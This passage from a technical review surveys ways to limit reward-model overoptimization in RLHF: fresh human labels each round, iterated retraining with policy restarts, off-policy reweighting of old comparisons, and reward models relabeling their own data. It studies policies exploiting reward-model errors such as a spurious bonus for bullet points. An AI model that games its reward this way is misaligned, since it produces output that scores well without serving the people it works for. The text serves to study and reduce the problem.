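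These results apply to reward models only by analogy, because the loops edit instructions, and fixed rules score the answers as right or wrong. Their scores were inflated because they used few items, so adding items reduced the inflation. Scoring more prompts doesn't change a reward model's errors. The closer equivalent to the 16 or 256 items is therefore the set of human comparisons used to train the held-out reward model, which is much more expensive to enlarge.

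### New human labels for each round

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues did this about once a week by asking raters to compare responses from their best current policies, adding the new comparisons to the old ones, and training new reward models and policies on the combined data. The latest policies produced more high-scoring responses, so the new comparisons added data at high scores, where data had been scarce and the reward models least reliable. Since reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied, the team collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

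A control experiment tested whether the benefit came simply from having more data. It compared two policies, each trained using about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons from the early models, while the other used equal shares from the early models, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. However, the final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of test comparisons from the early models, 70% from best-of-N and 67% from the weekly policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the reward model may learn less from later rounds of labels.

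Developers can also test the old reward model on new comparisons before adding them to the next one's training data. Bai and colleagues found that raters' judgements of policies during training did not match the reward model's predictions.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared different ways of running such a process over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and optimized a policy with 410 million parameters against it.

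| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest, all so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round | All so far worked best |
| Which reward to use | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Combining small reward models brought no clear benefit |
| Where to start the policy | The original fine-tuned policy, the latest policy, or a point between old and new weights | The original policy was the most reliable |

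When each round restarted from the original policy, overoptimization tended to shrink from one round to the next. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive at high KL, whichever comparisons the researchers used. Even a reward model trained on only the latest comparisons did better than the first round's model, though it had no more data, so where the comparisons come from must matter as well as how many there are. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

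Restarting the policy removes bad behavior it learned from earlier reward models, while the new reward model can still learn from the comparisons that exposed that behavior. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar risk in repeated DPO, where errors from noisy labels can accumulate as each round's policy becomes the reference for the next.

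Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to supply the labels and evaluate the policies, so their experiment can't show what happens when every round of labels has the same bias, as human labels may.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the reward model without new labels. After a period of training, they retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight for a comparison is

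$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}.$$

This can help when a reward model isn't flexible enough to be accurate everywhere. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to an outcome that rises and then falls, the line predicted 0.95 at $t=1$, where the true outcome was 0. Giving most of the weight to data near $t=1$ would bring that prediction close to 0.

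On a summarization task, a gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with this method, compared with 62.9% with ordinary PPO. The reweighting was very weak because the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. This turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of each stage. In a separate test with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement may therefore have come from the new KL penalty.

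Reweighting makes better use of the existing data but adds no new information, so it cannot correct an error that none of the original comparisons reveal.

### Labels from the old reward model

A cheaper way to cover the latest policy's responses is to label them with the existing reward model and train a new one on those labels, but the new model then learns the old one's errors. If the labels are the old model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, the loss is lowest when the new model predicts the same probabilities, and therefore the same score differences. More labels of this kind only make the new model a closer copy of the old one. If each label instead gives only the response that the old model scores higher, the new model will also tend to exaggerate the score differences, because a response with a 73% chance of winning is always labeled the winner.

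Suppose the old model adds 0.10 to a score for each bullet point, although raters don't care about bullet points. With enough human comparisons, a new model could learn to give no bonus. If it learns only from the old model's labels, it will keep the full 0.10. An equal mixture of human and old-model labels would leave a bonus of about 0.05.

The experimental evidence is limited. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses with synthetic labels. Its win rates were lower than ordinary PPO's in three of four settings (57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, 72.8% against 80.5%, and 60.8% against 66.1%) and slightly higher in the fourth (23.6% against 21.3%). The researchers had to write their own version of the method, mostly ran it once per setting, and trained it on fewer samples than PPO in the summarization settings. The earlier experiment on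 filtering mislabelled pairs provides more direct evidence, since a reward model that chose its own training pairs did worse than one trained without filtering.

Several recent methods nevertheless use reward models to clean their own training data. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) first uses a vote among several reward models to decide which labels to reverse. It then keeps the pairs whose labels match its current reward model's predictions, trains a new model on them and filters the data again with that model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) revises labels that strongly conflict with a model's predictions, arguing that when few labels are wrong, such a conflict is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a model error.

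That argument also requires the model to be more accurate than the labels. If a fraction $p_\ell$ of labels and $p_m$ of the model's verdicts are wrong, independently of each other, the chance that the label is the wrong one when they disagree is

$$\frac{p_\ell(1-p_m)}{p_\ell(1-p_m)+p_m(1-p_\ell)}.$$

If 25% of labels and 15% of the reward model's verdicts are wrong, and the errors are independent, the label is wrong in 65% of disagreements, so following the model helps. If only 5% of labels are wrong, that share falls to 23%, and following the model usually replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Acting only on strong disagreements should make the model right more often on ordinary responses. But optimization finds responses that the model confidently overrates, so its confidence is unreliable on those responses.

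*GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains a reward model partly on its own labels, calls the spread of errors from noisy labels a main challenge and filters out unreliable labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines a model's current verdict with the average of its verdicts from earlier rounds. This can remove mistakes that change from round to round, but it won't catch a bias that the model shows in every round, such as favouring bullet points.
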